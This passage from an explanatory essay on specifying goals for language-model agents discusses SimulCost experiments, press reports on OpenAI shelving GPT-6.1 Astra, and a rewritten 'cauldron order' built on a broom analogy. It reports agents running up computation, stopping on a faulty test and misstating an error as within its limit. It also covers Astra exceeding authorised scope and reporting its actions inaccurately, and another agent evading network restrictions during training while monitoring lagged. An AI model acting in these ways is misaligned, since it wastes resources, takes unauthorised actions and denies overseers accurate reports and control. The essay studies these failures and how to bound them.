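Both documents describe the intended objective, but neither is a utility function that the model calculates before it acts. Developers still have to train the model to follow them. Training can fail to teach a goal written in English, just as it failed to teach the CoinRun agent to seek the coin. A good document makes such a failure easier to recognise, because people outside the company can compare the model's behaviour with the document.

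### When language-model agents stop

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a program, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result. The model then either chooses another action or signals that the job is finished. Unless the software sets a limit, the agent stops when the model decides that it has done enough.

*SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of decision with physics simulations. In a typical task, a model had to choose how finely to divide the space in which a fluid flows. A finer grid is more accurate, but the computation required can rise with the square or cube of the resolution. The model could run the simulation up to ten times. After each run, it received a pass or fail on an accuracy test and the total computation used so far, measured by counting the simulator's main operations.

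Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 2,304 of these tasks. They reached the required accuracy in 66% to 81% of them, but typically spent 1.5 to 2.7 times as much as a simple program that scanned the possible settings. Asking GPT-5 to reason for longer made no significant difference overall.

One of the published runs closely resembles the broom with the full cauldron. The model passed the test on its first attempt, then kept doubling the resolution:

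| Resolution | Difference from a finer run | Passed? | Total cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.346 | Yes | 2.7 million |
| 40 | 0.206 | Yes | 21.8 million |
| 80 | 0.137 | Yes | 114 million |
| 160 | 0.195 | Yes | 703 million |
| 320 | 0.262 | Yes | 5.1 billion |
| 640 | Infinite | No | 40.6 billion |

Cao and colleagues say the work increased more than 1,500-fold, but their own figures give about 15,000-fold. The extra work improved the result only until the third run. The measured difference then grew, and the last simulation failed.

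The instructions may have contributed to this. The researchers told the models that every attempt added to the cost. But a sample prompt for a similar task begins with a request for "the optimal parameter". It has instructions to refine the choice after each test and lets the model decide when to stop, but no instruction to stop at the first result that passes. The small models in *BioBlue*, which pushed bounded quantities far past their targets, also had instructions to optimise.

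The limit of ten runs did not help, because the model used that much computation in only six. Each run used roughly five to eight times as much as the one before. A limit of 27 million on total computation, about ten times what the first success used, would have allowed the second run and prevented the third, provided the software estimated each run's computation before starting it. A designer should therefore limit the resource that matters, which may not be the number of steps.

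In another run, a model stopped too early. It was choosing how small the changes in a heat calculation had to become before the program treated it as finished. It chose a setting so loose that the program finished after one step. The accuracy test then repeated the calculation with a setting ten times stricter, but the program still finished after one step. The two results were identical, so the test passed and the model stopped.

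Cao and colleagues blame the model for not noticing that a perfect score on the first try was suspicious. That is fair, but the test was also faulty, since a calculation could pass by doing almost nothing. The apprentice would make the same mistake if he accepted two matching readings from a stuck float. He could test his completion check on an empty cauldron beforehand.

A third model spent most of its attempts on nearly identical settings. It stopped at an error of 0.000307 and incorrectly reported that this met the limit of 0.0003. One line of code could have compared the two numbers correctly, so there was no need to rely on the model's own assessment.

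The researchers chose these runs to illustrate different failures and do not report how often each kind occurred. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The models had no access to search programs, which a working engineer would probably have given them. Cao and colleagues recommend providing such programs when high accuracy matters.

### Authorised scope and GPT-6.1 Astra

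An agent can also stop at the right time but do things along the way that nobody has allowed. Its authorised scope is the set of actions it may take and resources it may use. This scope depends partly on the owner's choice, so an agent cannot always infer it from general knowledge of what people want.

In September 2026, partly for this reason, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back for instructions. In some tests it also failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

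NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* mentions the model's progress on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making the model more persistent and keeping it from taking unsafe or unauthorised actions.

Suppose the rope at the well breaks at noon. A lazy broom goes back to its cupboard, even though a spare rope hangs on the wall. An overly persistent broom takes the rope from a neighbour's well. The apprentice wants the broom to use the spare or, if there isn't one, to come and ask. Training that rewards only a full cauldron favours taking the neighbour's rope over giving up, because it doesn't distinguish permitted ways of succeeding from forbidden ones.

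The public evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra is limited. It comes from press accounts of a *Wall Street Journal* report and remarks by OpenAI, and includes no failure rates or descriptions of the tests. It leaves open whether training for persistence caused the other problems, but it does show that OpenAI, despite its commercial interest in thinking well of its own models, did not trust this one to stay within the limits of an order.

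Telling an agent not to do something also doesn't prevent it from doing it. Mint reports that on 20 September another OpenAI agent, which was supposed to work offline, got round its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for roughly two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. A designer who relies on monitoring therefore has to consider how much an agent can do between the alarm and the shutdown.

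### The cauldron order, rewritten

If the broom is a language-model agent, the apprentice might turn his earlier checklist into this order:

> Fill the large cauldron from the well by 1 pm. When you think the water has reached the 90% mark, ask the cook to check. If she agrees, stop, and don't do anything more to make sure. Use one ordinary bucket and carry no more than 15 loads. Don't use other brooms or any other source of water. If you can't finish within these limits, stop and tell me why. Stop at once if the cook or I tell you to. At the end, put the bucket away and report what you did, including anything that went wrong.

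This is much shorter than a complete utility function, and it doesn't mention flooding, the cook's safety or the sorcerer's books. What he can leave out depends on whether the broom could know it without being told, and on how bad a mistake would be.

| Part of the job | Does he need to say it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Don't flood the floor or hurt anyone | Usually not | Almost everyone wants this, and human text is full of examples |
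| Keep water away from the books | Not if the broom can see them | It can infer the risk from ordinary knowledge |
| The large cauldron, the 90% mark and 1 pm | Yes | These are his choices, and other choices would be just as reasonable |
| Stop when the cook agrees | Yes | Otherwise the broom may keep checking or improving the result |
| At most 15 loads | Yes, with a counter that blocks the sixteenth | The broom may miscount or decide that one more load is worthwhile |
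| No other brooms or water sources | Yes, with the broom cupboard locked | Only he can decide what the broom may use |
| Report what happened | Yes, and he should check it | A false report can hide any other failure |

The apprentice should also mention anything unusual that the broom cannot see. If the library door does not shut properly and the floor slopes towards the shelves, even a sensible broom might leave a full bucket in the wrong place.

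The broom still has to interpret some of the words in the order. Any reader with common sense would know that "ordinary bucket" rules out a bathtub, but it may be unclear whether a slightly larger bucket is acceptable. That doesn't matter for a cauldron of water. If the job involved money, dangerous chemicals or access to other people's computers, the apprentice would need to set an exact limit and enforce it with something the agent could not change.

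He can use the same approach for the books. If they are cheap and easy to replace, he can trust the broom to keep them dry. If they are the only copies, he should tell the broom to stay out of the library and lock the door before it starts.
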